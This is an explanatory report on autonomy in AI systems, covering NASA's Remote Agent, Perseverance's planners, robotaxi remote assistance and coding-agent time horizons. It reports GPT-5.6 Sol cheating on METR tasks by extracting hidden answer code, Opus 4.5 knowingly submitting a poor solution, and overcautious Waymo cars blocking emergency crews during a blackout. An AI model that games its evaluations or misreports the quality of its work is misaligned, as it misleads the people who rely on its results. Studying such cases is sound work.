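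On Monday, May 17, at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time, a message from the probe confirmed that Remote Agent was in control. While making its first plan, the planner alarmed the team by trying and abandoning many more options than it had in rehearsal, but the plan was correct. The team later found that the probe's file of target asteroids differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem.

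The team then simulated a fault by feeding Remote Agent false readings that showed the camera's switch stuck on. Remote Agent tried repeatedly to turn the camera off, then made a new plan that left it on. The simulated fault also kept the real camera on, as the project had asked. Remote Agent then turned the probe toward asteroids, photographed them while out of contact with Earth, and started the engine.

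By about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, Remote Agent had clearly failed to turn the engine off on schedule. The plan had stopped, although the spacecraft was healthy and the rest of the software was still running. The ground team sent low-level commands through the executive to gather information, then ended the test. By late afternoon the team had found a programming error, and it soon wrote a correction.

JPL's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for 29 hours, starting Monday morning. The team noticed the problem after about 20 hours, so the plan was stuck for at least the last nine of those hours. The release also credits Remote Agent with diagnosing its own problems and supplying all the clues to the bug, but people found the error, using the detailed activity records that Remote Agent sent.

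Overnight, the team designed a six-hour test to cover the remaining objectives and tried it on a ground computer. On Wednesday the project approved the new test but refused to install the correction, because the team hadn't tested it enough. The software that flew on Friday therefore contained the same error, and the team prepared a procedure in case it recurred.

It did not, but on Friday, May 21, another problem arose as the engine was starting. A status message to Remote Agent was lost, and Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence because it had no confirmation that the engine had changed state. Nayak and colleagues call this response correct. From then on, Remote Agent's record of the engine's state was wrong, but this did no harm. Bernard and colleagues had not found the cause when they wrote the final report. They had known that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Repeating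 the readings at intervals would have fixed this, but they considered that fix beyond the scope of the experiment.

Remote Agent handled Friday's three simulated faults. It reset an electronics unit that had stopped communicating, recognized that a sensor had failed rather than the device it was measuring, and switched to a different set of thrusters when one was stuck.

### What 100% of the objectives covered

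NASA announced that the experiment had met 100% of its validation objectives. The first general objective was to show that Remote Agent could command a spacecraft for an extended period, but the team translated this into a list of required capabilities that didn't include a minimum running time. For example, the planner had to make plans on board, reject low-priority goals that it couldn't achieve and replan after a simulated failure. Livingstone had to confirm that commands had worked and diagnose faults.

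An objective counted as met once the flight had demonstrated that capability, so the team could estimate 70% for a test that ended with the plan stuck and the engine still on. The 100% doesn't measure reliability or mean that Remote Agent completed the two-day test. Three of the objectives required human intervention: changing the goals from the ground, sending low-level commands and correcting Livingstone's record of the spacecraft's state.

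It is unclear whether the flight met one objective, which was for the executive to run plans made on the ground as well as on board. The canceled 12-hour test would have demonstrated this, but neither Bernard and colleagues nor Nayak and colleagues describe the executive running a ground-made plan during the two tests that took place.

### How two processes came to wait for each other

The error that stopped the plan was in the executive, which ran many *threads*, processes that take turns on one processor. A scheduler switches between them, and its timing can vary from run to run. Pecheur points out in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that a successful test therefore doesn't guarantee that the software will work the next time, even with the same inputs. Remote Agent also didn't quite fit the definition of an agent function, because the same history of percepts could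 lead to different actions depending on when the scheduler switched threads.

A *model checker* addresses this problem by exploring every possible ordering of events in a simplified version of a program. In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, a group at Ames applied one called SPIN to the executive's core services. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that it led them to five errors. Four were concurrency errors, which arise when threads interleave in unexpected ways, and the fifth made the program do some work twice. The developers said that testing would probably have missed them.

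One of the four errors involved a thread that monitored for faults. The thread checked for changes and, if there were none, slept until the next signal. If a fault occurred after the check but before the thread was asleep, the thread missed the signal. Havelund and colleagues recommended a *critical section*, which prevents the scheduler from switching threads between the check and the sleep.

Programmers later made the same mistake in another part of the executive. There, two threads took turns waking each other. Thread A waited for signal 1 and then sent signal 2, while thread B waited for signal 2 and then sent signal 1. A counter recorded how many times each signal had gone out, so that a busy thread could tell whether it had missed one. The failure happened like this, using 7 as an example of a count:

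1. When A last looked, the counter for signal 1 was at 7. It is still at 7, so A decides to sleep until the next signal 1.
2. Before A is asleep, the scheduler switches to B.
3. B sends signal 1, and the counter rises to 8. No thread is asleep waiting for that signal, so it has no effect.
4. B goes to sleep until signal 2 arrives.
5. The scheduler returns to A, which goes to sleep without checking the counter again.

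A sends signal 2 only after it wakes, and B sends signal 1 only after it wakes, so both sleep forever. This situation, called a *deadlock*, stopped the plan before the executive reached the command to turn off the engine. It could happen only if the scheduler switched threads within a tiny interval, which according to JPL had never occurred in about 3,000 runs on the ground.

Livingstone could not help, because its model covered switches, thrusters and sensors but not the executive's threads. AIXI has a similar limitation. Remote Agent's planner modeled a few of its own activities, such as making the next plan, but Remote Agent had no model of how its software could fail.

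### What the simplified models left out

After the deadlock, the model-checking group challenged itself to find the error. On Friday, May 21, it received the executive's source code, knowing only that the failure involved communication between the planner and executive processes. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code. The others wrote a simplified version in Java, and by Sunday morning their model checker had found the deadlock. By then people had done much of the work themselves, because members of both teams had recognized the pattern from 1997.

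Both searches depended on abstraction, because the number of states a model checker must explore grows exponentially with the size of the program. Thirty variables that can each be on or off have more than a billion combinations. In 1997 the group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks, which left SPIN at most about 200,000 states to explore. The model took 12 person-weeks to write, after which each check ran in 20 seconds or less.

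The group had not proved that its simplifications preserved every error. In the Java version, for example, the counter went from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0, because a counter that rises forever creates infinitely many states. A thread that missed exactly three signals would detect no change, a fault absent from the real program. The group later built a tool that replaces such counters with true-or-false statements, such as "the two counts are equal", and uses automated logic to keep the simplified program consistent with the original.

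The 1997 check missed the flight error because it covered only part of the executive and ended before programmers wrote the faulty code, not because of simplification. Havelund and colleagues explain that they were evaluating the technique, not certifying Remote Agent, and had no resources to check the rest. The Remote Agent team had concentrated its own tests on the models of the spacecraft and expected to test the underlying programs in the process.

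Those spacecraft models had gaps as well. The planner's tests assumed the probe's turns would take at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. Shortening the six-day test to two days also removed the spare time between tasks, and the planner sometimes failed to find a plan before its time limit. A fault might require a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day test. The team couldn't try them all, so it identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around and between them. It estimated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times.

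### Spacecraft autonomy in 2025 and 2026

Later planners have run for far longer than Remote Agent. One operated on the satellite Earth Observing One for more than 12 years, according to *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025). The paper's main subject, the Onboard Planner, has scheduled the work of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars since October 5, 2023.

*The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) explains that for more than two years after the rover landed in 2021, its ground team set the time of each activity in advance. The team had to allow extra time for every activity, and if one finished early, the rover stayed awake and wasted energy. The rover's Onboard Planner can instead start the next activity early or let the rover sleep. It also schedules the heating that motors and instruments need before use, which takes longer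 in the morning cold.

The new planner makes a schedule in an estimated 30 seconds or less, compared with Remote Agent's 50 to 90 minutes, partly because it never moves an activity after placing it. This may produce a worse schedule, but it suits a slow computer that has other critical work to do. Reich and Chien's colleagues could also test their planner with plans from about 500 Martian days of actual operations, whereas the Remote Agent team had to invent its scenarios before flight.

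*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the Onboard Planner had carried out more than 12,000 activities over more than 700 Martian days, revising its schedule an average of 16 times a day. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that scientific productivity rose by more than 10%. Scientists and engineers still choose the activities, and they sent more than 400 plans from the ground during that period, or roughly one every two days. The rover's autonomy therefore lies mostly in deciding when to do the activities they request.

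In December 2025, JPL also tried using AI to plan the rover's route. Human planners normally study images of the terrain and mark waypoints for the rover to drive between, usually no more than 100 meters apart. Anthropic's Claude models did this for the drives on December 8 and 10, using images and slope data from orbit. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the lengths of the drives as 210 and 246 meters.

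Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes Claude as having written the drive commands. In this report's terms, Claude was supervised software. It worked on the route beforehand and didn't control the rover. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars.

The rover had more independence once it was moving. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how the rover's navigation software chose between paths during the second drive. A signal from Earth takes about 20 minutes to arrive, so nobody could guide the rover around a rock in real time.

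## Driverless taxis and the people who assist them

Unlike a Mars rover, a taxi on a city street can send a question to a person and get an answer within seconds. The textbook description of an automated taxi leaves that person out. In the 2010 edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig set out the taxi's task under four headings:

| Part of the task | Automated taxi |
|---|---|
| Performance measure | a safe, fast, legal and comfortable trip; maximum profit |
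| Environment | roads, other traffic, pedestrians, customers |
| Actuators | steering, accelerator, brake, signal, horn, display |
| Sensors | cameras, sonar, speedometer, GPS, odometer, accelerometer, engine sensors, keyboard |

They add that the taxi should reach the right destination and disturb other drivers as little as possible, and that some of these goals conflict. The passenger uses the keyboard to enter a destination. They suggest that the taxi might also communicate with other vehicles, but they give it no way to ask its owner for help.

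In 2010 they called a fully automated taxi "somewhat beyond the capabilities of existing technology". Such taxis now carry passengers every day with no one at the wheel. About 8,000 were in commercial fleets at the end of 2025, according to an International Energy Agency figure (cited in Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). Waymo, the leading American operator, was running in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

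### Who drives, and under which conditions

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The levels depend on who performs the *dynamic driving task*, which means steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. Choosing the destination is not part of this task. Researchers have since proposed similar scales for software agents.

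| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when something goes wrong | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a person | a person | a person | no automation to limit |
| 1 | a person, with the system doing one of the two | a person | a person | limited |
| 2 | the system | a person | a person | limited |
| 3 | the system | the system | a person, when the system requests it | limited |
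| 4 | the system | the system | the system | limited |
| 5 | the system | the system | the system | wherever a person could drive |

A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which it can drive, which can include particular streets, speeds, weather and times of day. Russell and Norvig noted that the more restricted the environment is, the easier the design problem becomes. Their taxi, for example, would seldom encounter snow in Southern California. Today's driverless taxis are Level 4, so if something goes wrong, the car has to reach a *minimal risk condition* by itself, for example by pulling over and stopping.

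SAE advises against calling any of these systems "autonomous", though Waymo and Tesla both describe their taxis as "fully autonomous". Robotics researchers first used the word for systems that make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but it came to mean "automated". SAE objects that this broader use hides whether a vehicle depends on communication with anyone outside it. It recommends calling a vehicle that does "cooperative". People also disagree about which levels the word covers, and some state laws apply it from Level 3 upward. SAE also objects that in law, autonomy means self-government, whereas driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

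### Advice, remote driving and roadside recovery

J3016 distinguishes *remote assistance* from *remote driving*. In remote assistance, a person far from the car gives it information or advice while the car's own system continues to perform the driving task. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies which of these their staff do. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows its staff only to give advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares Aurora's staff to the dispatchers who tell human truck drivers about an unusual road closure. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still be safe, because it can pull off the freeway on its own.

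According to Waymo's letter, its agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and the system matches it with an available agent who has passed a test for that type of request. The agent might check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, and is then available for other requests. The exchange usually takes seconds, and Waymo states that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the situation itself before the agent answers. The car can also reject a suggestion or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

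At May Mobility, agents can approve driving choices that take the car outside its pre-approved behavior. Motional's agents can approve a plan or propose another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. These are shares of the total, so they don't show whether the cars need help less often.

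Only Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely. They may do so as a last resort, starting when the car is stopped or almost stopped, and at no more than 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. With it, a specially trained agent could prompt a car stuck in a lane of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. In 2025 an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, checked that Waymo's activities counted as remote assistance, not remote driving.

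When advice fails, somebody has to go to the car. Motional may send field staff. Waymo has an Event Response Team in the United States that deals with collisions, talks to police and arranges towing. Sometimes firefighters or police officers move the car themselves.

All the companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore unsafe advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, cites a federal investigation that casts doubt on this. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. This case shows that advice can change what a car does in traffic even when the person giving it can't control the steering or brakes, though a single case doesn't show how often cars accept bad advice.

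### How many people, and how often they help

About 70 Waymo agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. Waymo treats its ratio of agents to operating cars as a trade secret. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines.

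Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* takes these figures as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That may well be true, but the ratio can't establish it because each answer takes so little time. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 an hour. If an agent spent 30 seconds on each request, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven.

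Knowing how often the cars receive help would settle the question, but all seven companies refused to give Markey that figure. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its system performs, and that disclosing it would help competitors.

Hubbard reports, using California data, that Waymo's remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026. That is one stop every 206 miles, or about 4 per 100 rides. Passengers would be aboard for fewer of them, since nearly half the miles were driven empty. The average ride with a passenger aboard was 4.25 miles, so about 2 rides in 100 include a stop if the stops are spread evenly over the miles.

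These numbers cover only stops, so they would exclude questions a car sends while moving. They may also exclude short stops, because the state's Public Utilities Commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop lasting at least two minutes. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile over time. The rate of assisted stops was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, but two quarters are too few to contradict a longer trend.

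Another set of figures, California's reports of "vehicle immobilizations," will leave out remote advice altogether. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, companies must report each immobilization to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the term covers a car stopped in a traffic lane that people must retrieve or drive away, on the spot or remotely. A stop doesn't count if a remote agent's suggestion gets the car moving again.

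### The San Francisco power cut

A shared pool of agents works well as long as cars need help at different times. On Saturday, December 20, 2025, many needed it at once. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote agent before it goes. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday.

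According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the human agents fell behind. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or calling them back.

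Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic. It did not publish how long the stops lasted or where they happened.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a harder afternoon for the city's emergency services than Waymo's timeline suggests. Firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic, which they had to move so that other crews could get in. Another Waymo car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m.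 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes busy staff left many more unrecorded.

The shortage of people also affected Waymo's telephone line for emergency crews. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a later city hearing, Waymo apologized and blamed the surge in requests for its slow answers to both its cars and the hotline, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars.

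Waymo told Markey that a car waiting for remote assistance (RA) remains in control and continues to make its own decisions, but it told the commission that cars unsure about a dark signal "wait until their requests are addressed by RA agents." Both can be true, because a car that stands still is following its own program. However, standing still in an intersection during a blackout was the wrong choice for everyone else on the road.

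Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer questions. If a person marks the region, that one action replaces many separate answers. California's new rules address the emergency crews' complaints. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a requirement that companies answer the crews' calls within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it.

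### An autonomous car or a joint system?

On one reading, a car that receives occasional advice is still autonomous, just as a human taxi driver who radios a dispatcher about a closed street is still the one driving. J3016 supports this view, since it allows a Level 4 car to receive remote assistance. The remote agents don't monitor the traffic or brake for pedestrians. A quarter-second delay on the line to the Philippines would matter a great deal to a remote driver, but it matters much less to someone suggesting a route to a stationary car. On this reading, the power cut showed that Waymo's cars were too cautious. They could already recognize most dark signals, and the remedy was to let them proceed with fewer checks.

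The other reading is that the cars and the staff form a joint system. Markey's office argues that frequent human help undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. That argument depends on how often people help the cars, which the companies withheld, and one assisted stop every 206 miles is not obviously frequent. The power cut is better evidence, because it showed what happened when help was slow to arrive. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car and each request for help separately.

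The disagreement is partly about which task the car is supposed to perform. The dynamic driving task covers only the moment-to-moment driving, which the cars do without people. Russell and Norvig's taxi also has to reach its destination and stay out of other drivers' way. A car that stops safely but blocks an ambulance does well at the dynamic driving task and badly at this broader one, which sometimes requires help from staff. SAE's word "cooperative" fits this arrangement better than "autonomous". Since helping an agent counts as human intervention, every request that staff answer is an intervention, even if the car drives the next 200 miles alone.

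Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). As the fleet grows, better software could keep the everyday number of requests manageable, but an earthquake or another blackout could still stop many cars at once. SFMTA has therefore asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet and to release the number, length and location of stops so that cities can test those plans.

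## Coding agents: how long they work before a person steps in

A coding agent, which writes and changes computer programs, sends its questions to the person who gave it the task, whereas a Waymo car sends its questions to the company's employees. The person using a coding agent can usually decide how often it has to ask.

### From text predictor to agent

A language model continues text by assigning a probability to every token that might come next. Ordinary software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats. The model can't open a file or run a command on its own, and it retains nothing between calls, so its input must include any earlier context it needs. To turn it into an agent, engineers add a *scaffold*, also called a harness, which is software that sends the model its input, carries out the actions specified in its output and keeps a record. Anthropic's Claude Code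 and OpenAI's Codex are commercial scaffolds.

Developers train models to request tools in a fixed format that the scaffold can recognize. Suppose an online shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but its website charges customers who spend exactly $50. Fixing the bug might go like this:

1. The shop's owner describes the problem. The scaffold sends the description to the model along with general instructions and a list of tools for searching files, editing them and running commands.
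2. The model's continuation is a request to search the project for the word "shipping". The scaffold runs the search.
3. The scaffold adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. The result includes the faulty line, which makes shipping free only if the total is more than 50.
4. The model requests an edit that changes "more than 50" to "at least 50". The owner has set the scaffold to ask before it changes a file, so it waits for approval and then makes the edit.
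5. The model requests a run of the project's tests. One test fails, because it still expects a $5 charge on a $50 order.
6. The model writes a question about whether to change the test. It requests no tool, so the scaffold has nothing to run and the loop stops.
7. The owner says yes. The model requests the second edit, the owner approves it, and this time every test passes. The model writes a short summary and the loop stops again.

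The owner intervened three times, twice to give approval and once to answer a question. With automatic approval switched on, the owner would only have had to answer the question. An instruction to update outdated tests without asking would probably have made that unnecessary too, with no change to the model.

In the textbook's terms, the percepts are the owner's messages and the tools' results, and the actions are the model's messages and tool requests. The agent program is the model plus the scaffold's loop, since neither can turn percepts into actions alone. The architecture is the owner's computer plus the servers that run the model. The scaffold's tools are harder to classify because they are code, but they function as the model's sensors and actuators.

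The scaffold also controls how much of a long history is passed to the model. Two scaffolds can therefore send the same model different text after the same events and get different actions back. This means that changing the scaffold can change the agent function even when the model's weights stay the same.

Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold affects performance. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that one model's score on a benchmark of 89 tasks can vary by more than 20 percentage points depending on the scaffold. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no statistically significant difference in either of two comparisons. When it resampled its results many times, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a very simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold in 14.5%. Results this noisy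 could hide a moderate effect, and METR compared only competent scaffolds, while a public leaderboard may include weak ones.

The scaffolds did change how the agents behaved. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering to do more "if you want", although the fully automated test had no user. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR points out that people mostly use both products interactively and check the work as it goes.

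### The length of task an agent can finish

An agent's autonomy can mean how hard a task it can finish alone, how much it is allowed to do without asking, or how long it runs before someone steps in. These are separate measures, but people often quote a figure for one as if it measured another.

The best-known figure for what agents can do is METR's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages their successful times. The agent then tries each task six times without help. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

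P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If h is 2 hours and β is 0.6, for example, the agent succeeds on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent much less than two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

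| Model | Published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours to over 270 hours |

Newer models have since replaced all four. The growth surprised even people who follow it closely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March called that forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the test's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), so the test does little to distinguish between very capable agents. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

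The range for GPT-5.6 Sol depends instead on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in its simple scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the horizon is 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again, the agent scored well without doing what the designers wanted. Somebody needs to check an agent that does this in ordinary work.

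METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks, on which progress remains exponential, and more open-ended tasks, on which models are weaker. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

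Outside analysts trust the trend more than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the difference between individual testers would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that some doublings are harder than others. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30, so increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

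Even an accurate horizon measures performance only on self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since an employee who already knows the project would be faster. The gap between such tasks and daily work appears to be large. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six current models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure those estimated horizons, which are extrapolated from other benchmark scores. But if the true ratio is anywhere near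 that size, a horizon is a poor guide to how long a company can leave an agent to do ordinary work unsupervised.

### What an agent is allowed to do

An agent that can finish a five-hour task may still have to ask before it edits a file. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name five levels after the user's role. To show how the levels differ, they give the same agent the same request at each one, asking it to help the user work out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

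| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarizes reports on demand and completes lines of code. | has full control throughout |
| 2 | collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent reads the reports while the user analyzes the data. | can edit anything or take over the agent's work |
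| 3 | consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which topics to explore further and whether its sources are reliable. | can comment, pause it and request changes |
| 4 | approver | The agent asks only for logins, access to an analysis tool and a yes or no to its proposed report format. | can approve or refuse |
| 5 | observer | The agent chooses the questions, finds the data, runs the analysis and writes the report. | can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

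The model, tools and computer are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues think the risks of the top level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but say it may suit a closed environment where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

This scale is an imperfect measure of human intervention for two reasons. First, the user may be another AI agent, so a level 1 agent that waits for instructions at every step could still run all night without a person involved. Second, the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels partly measures capability. An evaluator runs the agent with no help, gradually adds help until the agent succeeds often enough, and assigns the level according to how much help it needed. Two agents with identical rules about when to ask could therefore end up at different levels because one is better at the task.

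Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 report on undersea robots, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, has a finer scale, with ten levels. At the fifth, the computer acts if the person approves, and at the sixth it gives the person time to stop it. From the seventh level up, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in whether the person finds out what it did. Feng and colleagues' scale doesn't separate these cases, because its observer can always read the log. Reuth Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) proposes levels of agency for AI teammates and argues that they should sometimes refuse an instruction that would be unsafe to follow, a possibility neither scale covers.

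A company deciding how to use an agent needs a rule for choosing a level. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a framework developed at ExxonMobil that rates each system twice, once for what it can do (C1 to C5) and once for what it may do (A1 to A5). The permission levels have informal names:

- **A1, "hands on":** a person calls the agent for each small task.
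- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent gives advice, and people carry it out.
- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent acts under supervision, and people must approve its actions or have a way to undo or limit the damage.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual steps.
- **A5, "mind off":** people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions.

The capability rating sets the highest level the company will consider, and a risk assessment can only lower that level. Zheng and colleagues rate advanced coding agents at C4, which would permit A4, but they expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. The level depends largely on whether people can undo the agent's actions. An agent that saves its changes in a version-control system, which keeps the old code, can have more freedom than one that sends commands to a chemical process.

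The ceiling is harder to justify than the rest of the framework. It limits systems at C1, which can do little more than recognize patterns, to A1. Under that rule, someone would have to activate a thermostat every time the room got cold. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a less capable system can have more freedom if its scope is narrow enough, which fits the thermostat much better.

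### How long agents run in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the few studies of what people let agents do. It draws on millions of interactions in Claude Code and in the service other companies use to build on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, the study measured *turns*. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

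The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It has declined somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users brought different work.

A long turn may include several human approvals, because the study doesn't count a request for permission to run a command as the end of a turn. The study reports approvals separately. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and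 step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users may also have had harder tasks.

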